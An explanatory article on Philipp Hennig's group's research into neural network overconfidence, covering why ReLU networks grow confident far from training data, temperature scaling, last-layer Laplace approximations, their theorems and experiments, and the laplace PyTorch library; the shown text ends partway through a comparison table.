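# Philipp Hennig's work on overconfidence in neural networks and Laplace approximations

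## Why neural networks are overconfident and what Hennig's group proposed

Philipp Hennig is a professor of machine learning at the University of Tübingen in Germany. Since 2020, he and several co-authors have argued that a short calculation after training makes a neural network less overconfident, without any retraining. Kristiadi (2022), in *Low-Cost Bayesian Methods for Fixing Neural Networks' Overconfidence*, a doctoral thesis Hennig supervised, described the aim as "making them know when they do not know". That is, a network should give its best guess a low probability when its training data offer little guidance about the input.

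A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and computes a probability for each possible class. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, often millions of numbers that training adjusts. The largest probability is the network's confidence, and a network is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the evidence or its accuracy warrants. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that is shown a picture of a pizza. The network still assigns probabilities to cat and dog, and nothing in ordinary training pushes them toward 50% each.

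*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) made the original case for using Laplace approximations to reduce overconfidence. Agustinus Kristiadi was then Hennig's doctoral student, and his second supervisor was Matthias Hein, also at Tübingen. The follow-up, *Laplace Redux* (2021), by Erik Daxberger, Kristiadi, Alexander Immer, Runa Eschenhagen, Matthias Bauer and Hennig, surveyed variants of the method and introduced a software library for it.

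Hennig's group was motivated partly by safety. Neural networks were moving into safety-critical uses, and the 2020 paper treats uncertainty as a matter of AI safety. Kristiadi explains that a good confidence estimate allows a system to hand a doubtful case to a human expert, which matters in a self-driving car or a medical diagnosis, where a confident error could be disastrous. The group also wanted a practical method that people could add to a network they already had. Bayesian methods, which treat the weights as uncertain quantities, already had a reputation for sensible uncertainty. But in a post for the blog Machine Learning for Science, Kristiadi and Hennig complained that even approximate versions were often impractical for large networks because they took a lot of computation and were hard to implement.

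Miani, whose thesis draws partly on a paper written with Hennig, finds that larger models and datasets reduce miscalibration but do not remove its cause, and that Bayesian methods are still not widely used because they require too much computation.

### Why confidence grows with distance

Each unit in a ReLU network outputs max(0, input), so it passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same units are active, meaning their inputs are positive, the whole network is a linear function of its input plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and computes one such function in each.

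Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what follows from this. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The scaled input may cross several regions, but there are only finitely many of them, and beyond some point it stays in one region for good. From there on the network's raw score for class k is

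f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k holds the slopes for class k in that region and a_k is a constant. The lead of the top class over each rival now grows in proportion to α. The softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, converts an ever larger lead into a probability ever closer to 1. With two classes, a lead of 2 means 88% confidence and a lead of 4 means 98%. At a lead of 20, confidence falls short of 100% by about two parts in a billion.

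The theorem covers almost every direction for scaling an input. It requires that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues thought a normally trained network would hardly ever break. Roughly speaking, such a network's confidence reflects how far an input is from the boundary between classes, regardless of its distance from the training data, and an input can be very far from both.

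The same paper acknowledges that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie in a fixed range, which limits how far a photograph can be scaled. Experiments are needed to show whether networks are overconfident on real but unfamiliar pictures.

Not all classifiers behave this way. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks return almost equal probabilities for all classes far from the training points, because their scores fade to zero there. For ReLU networks, they proposed a training method that adds noise images and penalises confident predictions on them and on the worst cases nearby. This reduced the overconfidence but requires retraining the network.

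### What temperature scaling can and cannot repair

Networks are also overconfident on familiar inputs, but this can be corrected with very little compute. The aim is calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and the share of its predictions that are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8. If the network is calibrated, about 80 of them are right. The paper measures miscalibration with the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence (the paper uses 15), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

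On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a much older five-layer design. Guo and colleagues linked the worse calibration to greater depth and width, to a training technique called batch normalisation, and to weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident about them.

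Their preferred remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a single constant T, fitted on held-out labelled examples, before the softmax. This doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. It reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), it remains the most popular method for calibrating classifiers. Researchers also use it on language models, whose calibration is fairly good after initial training but gets worse with later reinforcement learning and with chain-of-thought reasoning.

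A constant divisor does not prevent overconfidence far from the data. If the top class's lead grows without limit, so does a quarter of that lead, so setting T to 4 only means that an input must travel about four times as far to reach the same confidence. A huge T would increase that distance further, but it would also make the network far too unsure about ordinary inputs. Fitting T would not produce such a value anyway, because the fit uses only familiar examples. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Preventing overconfidence far from the data requires a divisor that grows as the input moves away from the data.

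### The Laplace approximation in three steps

Kristiadi and colleagues attribute overconfidence to keeping a single setting of the weights. Many other settings would fit the training data almost as well. Their predictions are similar near the data, which constrain them there, but can differ widely elsewhere. A Bayesian method averages over these settings, so it is less confident where their predictions differ. It starts from a prior, which is a distribution over weights before seeing any data, and updates it to a posterior, the distribution given the data. For a neural network, the exact posterior cannot be computed in practice because it involves an integral over millions of dimensions. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian.

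The procedure begins with ordinary training. Minimising the loss with weight decay amounts to looking for the most probable weights given the data and a Gaussian prior centred on zero. These weights are called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The prior variance is the assumed spread of the weights, and its inverse is the prior precision, a single number that users commonly tune again after training.

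Next comes the Gaussian:

p(θ | D) ≈ N(θ; θ_MAP, Σ), with Σ = [∇²L(θ_MAP)]⁻¹

Here θ is the list of weights, D is the training data and p(θ | D) is the posterior. N(θ; θ_MAP, Σ) is a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate θ_MAP, and its covariance matrix Σ describes how far the weights may vary in each direction. L is the training loss, including weight decay, and ∇²L is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves.

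The formula follows from a Taylor expansion of the loss L, which equals the negative log posterior up to a constant. The slope is zero at the minimum, so the loss is approximately quadratic nearby, and exponentiating the negative of a quadratic gives a Gaussian. The more sharply the loss curves at the minimum, the less uncertain a weight is. For a single weight, a second derivative of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, while a second derivative of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1.

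The last step is to average the network's predictions over this Gaussian:

p(y | x, D) ≈ ∫ p(y | x, θ) N(θ; θ_MAP, Σ) dθ

where y is a class and x a new input. One can draw a number of weight settings at random and average the resulting probabilities. For two classes there is also a convenient shortcut, which goes back to work from the early 1990s:

confidence ≈ σ( |f(x)| / √(1 + (π/8) v(x)) )

In this expression, f(x) is the trained network's raw score, v(x) is the variance in that score due to uncertainty about the weights, and σ is the logistic function, the two-class version of the softmax. A score of 4 gives 98% confidence if v(x) is zero and 79% if v(x) is 20. The square root acts as a temperature that varies with the input. It doesn't change the sign of the score, so the predicted class stays the same. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that, in two-class ReLU networks, it keeps confidence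 below a limit of less than 100% for inputs far from the training data.

The Gaussian is a crude approximation of the posterior. It matches the curvature at one point, and Kristiadi warns that it can be inaccurate further away. If the posterior has several separate peaks, the Gaussian is fitted around only one of them. Kristiadi and Hennig conceded in Machine Learning for Science that the approximation is "by no means perfect", but said it is often good enough in practice.

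### Why the last layer alone is cheap

The Hessian takes the most memory and computation because it has an entry for every pair of weights. A network with ten million weights has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. The 2020 paper therefore recommends holding every layer except the last at its trained values and fitting the Gaussian only to the last layer's weights, which makes the network just "a bit" Bayesian. If that layer connects 512 features to ten classes, it has 5,120 weights (ignoring constant terms) and a Hessian of about 26 million entries, or roughly 100 megabytes.

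Prediction also takes less computation, because the earlier layers process each input once and only the small final calculation needs repeating for different weights. Daxberger and colleagues report that drawing random weights for a whole network can give poor predictions with the usual approximations to the Hessian. The standard solution is to replace the network with a version that is linear in its weights. Restricting the method to the last layer avoids the problem without this replacement, because that layer is already linear in its weights.

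The earlier layers turn each input into a list of features, and a drawback of last-layer methods is that they treat those features as certain. If an unfamiliar picture happens to produce the same features as a familiar one, the two receive identical confidence.

Neither the Laplace approximation nor the Bayesian last layer was new. Pierre-Simon Laplace published the approximation in 1774, and David MacKay adapted it to neural networks in 1992, as Kristiadi recounts in his explainer *Modern Arts of Laplace Approximations*. Hennig took his doctorate in MacKay's group at Cambridge, according to the University of Tübingen's page *Prof. Dr. Philipp Hennig*. As networks grew, the Hessian became impractical to compute and the method fell out of favour. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) credits Ritter and colleagues with reviving it in 2018. They approximated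 each layer's block of the Hessian as a product of two much smaller matrices. Kristiadi and colleagues cite several earlier users of Bayesian last layers, and their own contribution was a theoretical reason to expect the shortcut to work.

### How researchers measure success

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the network was trained on, such as a house number shown to a network trained to recognise animals and vehicles. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed detecting such inputs by flagging those with low confidence. The usual score for this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Many papers also report the average confidence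 on unfamiliar inputs, where lower is better.

A classifier can be well calibrated but poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs, or the reverse. If it gave 70% confidence to every input and was right 70% of the time on familiar ones, it would be perfectly calibrated on those, but its AUROC would be 50%. A classifier that gave 99.9% confidence to every familiar input and 99.8% to every unfamiliar one would have an AUROC of 100% but still be severely overconfident on the unfamiliar inputs. With two classes, temperature scaling can greatly improve calibration while leaving the AUROC unchanged, because it does not change how inputs rank by confidence. Another common measure, the negative log-likelihood, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

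The most important alternative in these comparisons is the deep ensemble. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several copies of a network from different random starting points, with the data in a different random order each time, and averaged their probabilities. The copies' predictions tend to be similar on familiar inputs and to differ on unfamiliar ones, much as a Bayesian would want, although the method needs no prior or posterior. The recommended default of five networks requires five training runs and five passes for every prediction, whereas a last-layer Laplace approximation starts from a single trained network.

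## What the theorems prove about confidence far from the data

The theorems of Kristiadi and colleagues put a limit below 100% on a two-class network's confidence far from its training data. They do not guarantee that this limit is low, and in some networks it may be too close to 100% to make a practical difference.

### The formula for averaged confidence

The proofs rely on the probit approximation, a two-class shortcut for averaging predictions over the weights. Suppose uncertainty about the weights gives the network's raw score for some input a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance v. The averaged prediction is then the average of the logistic function σ over this Gaussian, and that average has no exact formula. The probit function Φ, the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a given value, has a similar S shape, and its average over the Gaussian has an exact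 formula.

Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, set out the derivation. Near zero, σ(a) is about 1/2 + a/4 and Φ(a) is about 1/2 + a/√(2π). Matching the slopes gives σ(a) ≈ Φ(λa), with λ = √(π/8), or about 0.63. Now Φ(λa) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable Z is smaller than λa. If a is itself Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the difference Z − λa is Gaussian with mean −λm and variance 1 + λ²v. The probability that this difference is negative is Φ(λm/√(1 + λ²v)), and converting back from Φ to σ gives

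averaged prediction ≈ σ( m / √(1 + (π/8) v) )

The last conversion is optional, because computers can evaluate Φ easily, but Mucsányi and colleagues found that it makes the result more accurate.

The divisor never changes the sign of m, so accuracy stays the same (Proposition 2.2 in the 2020 paper). Some other methods lack this guarantee, including Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions made with randomly chosen units switched off. The guarantee does not hold for more than two classes, because each class's score has its own variance and the different divisors can change which class scores highest.

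### Why confidence levels off

Multiply the input by a growing number d. As Hein and colleagues showed, the scaled input eventually stays in one region, where the network is linear. If the network has no biases (constant terms), scaling within that region multiplies m by d and v by d². The averaged prediction becomes

σ( d·m / √(1 + (π/8) d²v) ), which tends to σ( m / √((π/8) v) )

For large d, the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to d, so their ratio approaches a constant. With a single setting of the weights, there is no denominator, and the score grows without bound.

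Take an input with m = 2 at d = 1, and suppose that it is already in its last region:

| Confidence | d = 1 | d = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate only | 88% | practically 100% | 100% |
| Averaged, v = 1 | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| Averaged, v = 100 | 58% | 58% | 58% |

With v = 1, the network's confidence approaches a limit of 96% as the input moves infinitely far from the data, which is still overconfident. Raising v to 100 gives a reasonable limit but makes the network equally unsure at d = 1, so it would be badly underconfident if that input were familiar.

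The limit can be explained without the probit approximation. Far from the data, almost every setting of the weights gives a prediction close to 0% or 100%, so the average is the share of settings that favour the top class. For a Gaussian score this share is Φ(m/√v), which is 97.7% for v = 1 and 57.9% for v = 100. The approximation gives 96.1% for v = 1, which is slightly too cautious, and 57.9% for v = 100, which is accurate.

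Confidence in the v = 1 case also rises with distance. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that this always happens in networks without biases once the input has reached the last region along its ray. They used this result to show that the limit also caps confidence at finite distances.

In networks with biases, confidence can fall as d grows. For example, if m were 3 + 0.1d and v were d², confidence would fall from 93% at d = 1 to a limit of 54%. Confidence can also fall while the input is still crossing regions, before the theorem applies.

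### The bounds for the last layer and for all layers

The example uses one direction in input space. The theorems give a ceiling for every direction at once. For a Gaussian over the last layer only, Theorem 2.4 states that

limiting confidence ≤ σ( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min(Σ)) )

Here μ is the mean of the last layer's weights, ‖μ‖ is its length, and λ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of the weights' covariance matrix Σ, which is the variance in the direction where the weights vary least.

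The proof uses the fact that, far from the data, the features entering the last layer grow as d times some fixed vector u. The ratio inside σ therefore tends to |μ·u| / √((π/8) uᵀΣu). The numerator is at most ‖μ‖‖u‖, and uᵀΣu is at least λ_min(Σ)‖u‖². The length of u cancels, so the limit is at most ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min(Σ)) for every input.

This generality makes the bound weak, because it combines the largest possible score with the smallest possible variance. If ‖μ‖ is 2 and the smallest eigenvalue is 0.01, the bound is σ(31.9), which is below 100% by only about one part in 70 trillion. More training data usually weakens the bound further, because each example adds curvature and so reduces the smallest eigenvalue.

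The limit in a given direction may be far lower than the bound, but it can also be high. In one of the 2020 experiments, a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was still 99.9% confident on noise images scaled by 2,000, even with a last-layer Laplace approximation. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the eigenvalues of the covariance may have been too small.

Theorem 2.3 covers a Gaussian over all the weights:

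limiting confidence ≤ σ( ‖u‖ / (s_min(J) √((π/8) λ_min(Σ))) )

In this case, u contains the slopes of the network's score in the last region, and J contains the derivatives of those slopes with respect to the weights. The smallest singular value of J, s_min(J), measures how strongly the slopes respond to changes in the weights, in the input direction where they respond least. If it is zero, the bound places no limit on the network's confidence.

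The all-layer theorem also relies on approximating the network as linear in its weights, which the last-layer theorem does not need. The last-layer method also takes less compute, but it ignores any uncertainty about the features.

### How the prior and the data determine the variance

Both theorems hold for any Gaussian with some spread in every direction, even if it isn't a Bayesian posterior. In an appendix, Kristiadi and colleagues tried one with equal spread in all directions. Confidence far from the data still levelled off below 100%, but predictions near the data lost their structure. The advantage of a Laplace approximation is that it can give little variance to familiar inputs and a lot to unfamiliar ones.

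It does this through the curvature of the loss. If σ₀² is the prior variance and H is the curvature due to the data, the covariance is

Σ = ( I/σ₀² + H )⁻¹

In a direction where the data contribute curvature h, the variance of the weights is 1/(1/σ₀² + h), so it stays at the prior variance σ₀² when h is zero.

Consider a last layer with two features and a prior variance of 1 for each weight. The training data always activate the first feature and never the second. Suppose they contribute a curvature of 99 for the first weight and none for the second, so the posterior variances are 0.01 and 1. The first weight is 2, and weight decay has pulled the second to zero. For a familiar input with features (1, 0), the score is 2 and the confidence is 88%, with or without averaging over the weights. An unfamiliar input with features (1, 10) also has a score of 2, so the ordinary network is also 88%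 confident. But the variance of this score is about 100, so averaging lowers the confidence to 58%.

Proposition 2.5 describes how confidence depends on the prior variance σ₀². As σ₀² shrinks to zero, confidence returns to that of the ordinary network, and as σ₀² grows, confidence falls or stays the same for every input. The curvature limits the guaranteed drop, because even with an infinite prior variance, the posterior variance in a direction with curvature h is only 1/h. (The formula printed in the paper multiplies by the largest eigenvalue of H, but the proof implies dividing by it.) A very large prior variance would also make the network underconfident on familiar inputs, so tuning it involves a compromise.

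The variance also depends partly on the scale of the weights, which is arbitrary. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes. Pal and Rai (2026) proved in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* that this rescaling still changes the uncertainty in a standard Laplace approximation, because the prior assumes the same spread for every weight whatever its scale.

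In the two-feature example, rescaling the second feature's unit in this way turns the unfamiliar input's features into (1, 100) and lowers its confidence from 58% to 51%. Rescaling by 10 in the opposite direction raises the confidence to 84%. Adjusting the prior precision can compensate if every feature is rescaled by the same factor, but no single value can compensate for arbitrary rescaling of individual units. Pal and Rai rebalance each unit's incoming and outgoing weights to a standard ratio before fitting the Gaussian. They proved that the resulting uncertainty is the same for all rescaled versions of a network.

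### Whether this "fixes" overconfidence

The title of the 2020 paper says that being slightly Bayesian "fixes" overconfidence. The theorems support this in a narrow sense, since they show that confidence no longer approaches 100% as distance from the data grows. They do not show that it approaches 50%, as one would want from a two-class network with no relevant evidence. The paper's conclusion uses the weaker word "mitigate", as does Kristiadi's later thesis.

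The proofs cover only binary classification. Kristiadi and colleagues wrote that extending them to more classes was not straightforward, and tested the multiclass case by experiment instead.

The reliance on the probit approximation is a smaller concern, because for two classes the exact limit Φ(m/√v) is also below 100% whenever v is positive. For many classes, Mucsányi and colleagues bound the error of a related approximation, but they assume that the means and variances of the scores stay within a fixed range, and this assumption fails when the input grows without limit. The linear approximation in the all-layer theorem is a more serious concern, because far from the data a change in the early weights can alter the score in ways that the approximation does not capture.

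For image classifiers, the most serious limitation is the fixed range of pixel values, which Hein and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation of their own theorem. If the brightest pixel in a photograph is at half the maximum, the photograph can be scaled by a factor of at most 2. The 2020 paper tests factors of 100 and 2,000 and states that the results are no longer images. A picture of an unfamiliar object lies within the normal pixel range, so the theorems give no useful guarantee about it.

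### Adding infinitely many features

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig soon addressed the high limit in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020, published at NeurIPS 2021). They acknowledged that the earlier bound "can be loose" and that Bayesian networks could still be overconfident far from the data. They traced the problem to how fast the variance grows. The mean score and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to d, so neither ever dominates. If the variance grew faster than d², uncertainty would eventually dominate.

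Their solution adds a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to the network's output. To construct it in one dimension, imagine ReLU units placed at regular intervals along a line, each of which becomes active at its own point c. At position x, a unit that has become active contributes (x − c)² to the variance. As x grows, each active unit contributes more and further units become active. With infinitely many units, the sum becomes an integral:

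∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³/3

The variance therefore grows with the cube of distance. For inputs with many dimensions, the method constructs such a process in both directions along each dimension and averages the variances.

Close to the origin, x³ is tiny, so if one centres and scales the data to lie there, the extra variance hardly affects familiar inputs, and one can add it to a trained network without retraining. It leaves the mean score unchanged. Far from the origin, the ratio inside σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so confidence tends to 50% with two classes and to 1/C with C classes.

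The proof uses the linear approximation and a multi-class version of the probit approximation. Daxberger and colleagues note that this version ignores correlations between the class scores. That should not affect the limit, because the added noise is independent for each class and eventually outweighs everything else, leaving each class equally likely to have the highest score. The added uncertainty comes from a built-in assumption that inputs far from the origin are unfamiliar, not from the data.

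In the earlier example with m = 2 and v = 1, suppose the process adds a variance of 0.1 × d³. Confidence is still 84% at d = 1, rises to about 93% near d = 4, and then falls to 90% at d = 10, 72% at d = 100 and 58% at d = 1,000. Without the extension, it would stay at 96% from d = 10 onwards. At d = 2, a more realistic factor for a photograph, the extension lowers confidence only from 92% to 91%.

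Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also applied the process to the outputs of the network's hidden layers, where an unfamiliar picture may be far from the training data even if its pixels are not. One version of the method tunes the amount of variance at each layer on familiar images alone. Another also uses synthetic noise images and rewards low confidence on them.

On noise images scaled by 2,000, the extension reduced the average confidence of an all-layer Laplace approximation from 64.5% to 29.9% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The reduced confidence is still about three times the theoretical limit of 10%.

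The main experiment used unfamiliar inputs within the normal pixel range. It set the confidence threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar inputs that also passed, so lower is better. The figures are averages over several sets of unfamiliar images. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Unfamiliar inputs accepted | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
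|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28.2% | 38.9% | 17.8% | 72.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 23.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% | 74.7% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8% | 29.8% | 15.7% | 69.5% |
| With extension, tuned on familiar images | 3.9% | 29.6% | 13.8% | 65.8% |
| With extension, tuned on noise images too | 3.6% | 24.2% | 9.6% | 63.0% |

The extension with noise tuning gave the best average on all four datasets, but the gains were uneven. Most of the improvement on MNIST came from uniform noise, where the share of accepted inputs fell from 99.7% to zero. For handwritten letters, which look much more like digits, it fell only from 23.3% to 21.7%. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 34.7% to 16.4% for greyscale pictures of clothing but only from 24.8% to 23.3% for house numbers. (The results for individual test sets do not average exactly to the figures in the table.)

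Tuning on noise images also made calibration worse. On CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error was 2.8% for last-layer Laplace, 3.6% for the extension tuned on familiar images and 12.5% for the extension tuned on both familiar images and noise. This last network was clearly underconfident, with an average confidence of 85.9% on familiar photographs and an accuracy of 94.3%, although the paper describes the deterioration as slight.

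## The authors' own experiments and the laplace library

The theorems cover only two-class problems and inputs far outside the range of real photographs, so the case for using the method on image classifiers rests on experiments. In those run by Hennig's group, last-layer Laplace usually made networks much less confident on unfamiliar inputs, but it helped far less in telling unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones.

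### The 2020 experiments

Kristiadi and colleagues used LeNet, a small network design from the 1990s, for handwritten digits, and the 18-layer ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They averaged results over ten runs. To get inputs far from the data, they generated 2,000 images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values by 2,000, or by 100 in the two-class experiments. They also tested images from other datasets.

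The table gives the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 network. The figures in brackets are AUROCs for separating the unfamiliar inputs from familiar photographs.

| | Familiar photographs | House numbers | Noise × 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (MAP) | 97.1% | 62.5% (95.8%) | 98.7% (10.9%) |
| Temperature scaling | 95.4% | 54.6% (96.1%) | 98.4% (10.0%) |
| Last-layer Laplace | 92.8% | 45.9% (96.4%) | 17.4% (100%) |
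| All-layer Laplace, Kronecker-factored | 86.5% | 43.0% (94.8%) | 61.8% (87.6%) |

An AUROC of 10.9% means that noise received higher confidence than a familiar photograph in about 89% of comparisons. Last-layer Laplace completely reversed this. It lowered confidence on house numbers by 16.6 points but raised the AUROC by only 0.6 points, because the ordinary network already detected these images well. Temperature scaling produced about half of each change on house numbers but almost no change on the noise.

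Results on MNIST were less favourable. Last-layer Laplace left confidence on the scaled noise at 99.9%, with an AUROC of 9.6%, while the Kronecker-factored version over all layers gave a confidence of 55.6% and an AUROC of 97.3%. Neither version was reliably better on noise, since the last-layer version was clearly better on CIFAR-10.

In the two-class experiments, the network had to separate the two classes hardest to tell apart. Last-layer Laplace reduced confidence on scaled noise to between 51% and 68%, close to the ideal of 50%. But it also reduced confidence on familiar digits from 99.9% to 79.4%. Accuracy stayed the same, so the network had become badly underconfident on these digits unless it was misclassifying a fifth of them.

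Last-layer Laplace improved calibration on familiar images for three of the four multi-class datasets. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the expected calibration error from 13.1% to 3.6%, matching temperature scaling. It did better than temperature scaling on CIFAR-100 (4.8% against 6.4%) and worse on SVHN (5.2% against 2.1%). On MNIST, the error rose from 6.7% to 6.9%.

Speed was the strongest argument for applying the Laplace approximation to only the last layer. Predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.2 seconds with the ordinary network, 1.7 seconds with last-layer Laplace and 151 seconds with the Kronecker-factored version over all layers. The all-layer version had to run 20 randomly drawn networks on every image. Fitting the last-layer approximation took another 23 seconds, but this only had to be done once.

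### Tuning the prior variance on noise

The prior variance controls how far confidence falls, so the way the group chose it affects how one should read these results. Kristiadi and colleagues picked the value that minimised

−(1/m) Σ [ log p(correct class | familiar image) + 0.25 × H(noise image) ]

where m is the number of validation images and H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The first term favours confident, correct answers on familiar images, and the second favours uncertainty on random noise. They considered familiar images alone inadequate for this purpose, because such images say nothing about confidence far from the data.

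The noise tests therefore used a scaled-up version of the inputs that had guided the tuning. They check whether the method can produce low confidence on noise, but they are weaker evidence about how it handles inputs nobody anticipated. The comparison with temperature scaling was also uneven, because the group fitted the temperature only to familiar images. That probably made little difference far from the data, where no reasonable temperature would have helped. Rewarding uncertainty on noise may also have contributed to the underconfidence on familiar digits.

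In an experiment in the paper's appendix, the method gave little protection against noise within the normal pixel range. Kristiadi and colleagues started from random noise images and adjusted the pixels over 40 steps to make the ordinary CIFAR-10 network as confident as possible. Last-layer Laplace was still 99.7% confident on the resulting images, and the Kronecker-factored version was 99.2% confident. When they applied the same procedure to noise scaled by 2,000, last-layer confidence was 17.4%.

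The group also added Laplace approximations to networks trained with outlier exposure, a method that teaches a network to be unsure about a set of outside images. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way had an average confidence of 10.8% on pictures of house numbers, close to the 10% minimum for ten classes, and an AUROC of 98.8%. Last-layer Laplace did not improve either figure. Outlier exposure was thus much more effective than the Laplace approximation on unfamiliar pictures. But it left the network 99.1% confident on scaled noise, an extreme kind of input, and adding last-layer Laplace reduced this to 25.0%.

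### Four choices in the laplace library

Before 2021, researchers who wanted a Laplace approximation usually had to write hundreds of lines of code. Daxberger and colleagues released laplace, a library for the PyTorch machine learning framework, to replace this work with a few commands. The user has to make four choices.

A Laplace approximation can treat all the weights, a selected subset or only the last layer as uncertain. For networks that have already been trained, Daxberger and colleagues found that using only the last layer usually gave better results than using all the weights, and took less computation.

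**How to approximate the Hessian.** The exact Hessian of a neural network can have negative curvature in some directions, which would imply a negative variance. The library therefore uses substitutes such as the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix:

G = Σₙ Jₙ Λₙ Jₙᵀ

For training example n, Jₙ contains the derivatives of the network's scores with respect to the weights, and Λₙ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the scores. With two classes, Λₙ is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the examples with the most uncertain predictions constrain the weights most.

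G is as large as the Hessian, so users generally simplify it further. For the earlier last layer with 512 features and ten classes, a diagonal approximation keeps 5,120 of the 26 million entries and ignores all correlations between weights. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) stores one 512 × 512 matrix for the features and one 10 × 10 matrix for the classes, about 262,000 numbers, and takes their Kronecker product when needed. KFAC assumes that the features are independent of the gradients of the scores.

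Daxberger and colleagues compared these options on a small network trained on pictures of clothing, this time treating all the weights as uncertain. KFAC was almost as fast as the diagonal version and took about half as long as the full matrix. They judged KFAC's performance similar to the full matrix's, which was true for accuracy and log-likelihood. But for detecting unfamiliar images, the full matrix had an AUROC of 87.6%, compared with 83.6% for KFAC and 83.2% for the diagonal version.

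**How to tune the prior.** Users can tune the prior precision on validation data, with or without unfamiliar examples. The alternative is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the training data after averaging over the weights. The Laplace approximation provides an estimate of it:

log Z ≈ −L(θ_MAP) + (D/2) log 2π + ½ log det Σ

Here D is the number of weights, and L includes the prior's normalising constant. A very narrow prior makes large weights improbable, while a very wide one spreads its probability over many settings that fit badly. The best prior variance lies in between, and is about 4 for a single weight that the data fix firmly at 2. This method needs no validation data, but it doesn't reward uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs.

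To make predictions, the library can draw random samples and average the results, or use a formula. For several classes, the extended probit approximation divides each class's mean score by √(1 + (π/8)v), where v is that class's own variance, and then applies the softmax. The library can also use the Laplace bridge, which converts the Gaussian into a distribution over class probabilities. Daxberger and colleagues found that the bridge took the same amount of computation as the probit formula but typically gave worse results.

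By default, the library uses the last layer, a KFAC version of the Gauss-Newton matrix, marginal likelihood tuning and the probit formula. Written out in full, these settings take four commands:

```
la = Laplace(model, "classification",
             subset_of_weights="last_layer", hessian_structure="kron")
la.fit(train_loader)
la.optimize_prior_precision(method="marglik", pred_type="glm")
probabilities = la(x, pred_type="glm", link_approx="probit")
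```

The 2021 paper is subtitled "Effortless Bayesian Deep Learning", and Daxberger and colleagues expected the defaults to perform decently in most cases. The library's later README, *Laplace*, is more cautious. It says that "one should not expect Laplace to work automatically" and tells users to experiment with the Hessian approximation, the tuning method and the prediction method. Its example uses a diagonal Hessian over all the weights, which the paper advised against.

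### Comparison with other Bayesian methods

Daxberger and colleagues tested the library against deep ensembles of five networks and against three other Bayesian methods. Variational Bayes learns a distribution over the weights during training. Cyclical stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo collects weight settings as a modified training process moves around the posterior. SWAG continues training an existing network and fits a Gaussian to the weights it passes through.

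They trained a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers, pictures of scenes and rooms, and CIFAR-100. The table gives averages over these three unfamiliar datasets, along with the memory each method needs.

| | Confidence | AUROC | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (MAP) | 76.1% | 92.1% | 11 MB |
| Last-layer Laplace, default | 69.0% | 92.2% | 12 MB |
| Last-layer Laplace, robust variant | 55.7% | 92.4% | not given |
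| Deep ensemble | 65.4% | 94.0% | 55 MB |
| Variational Bayes | 58.8% | 88.7% | 22 MB |
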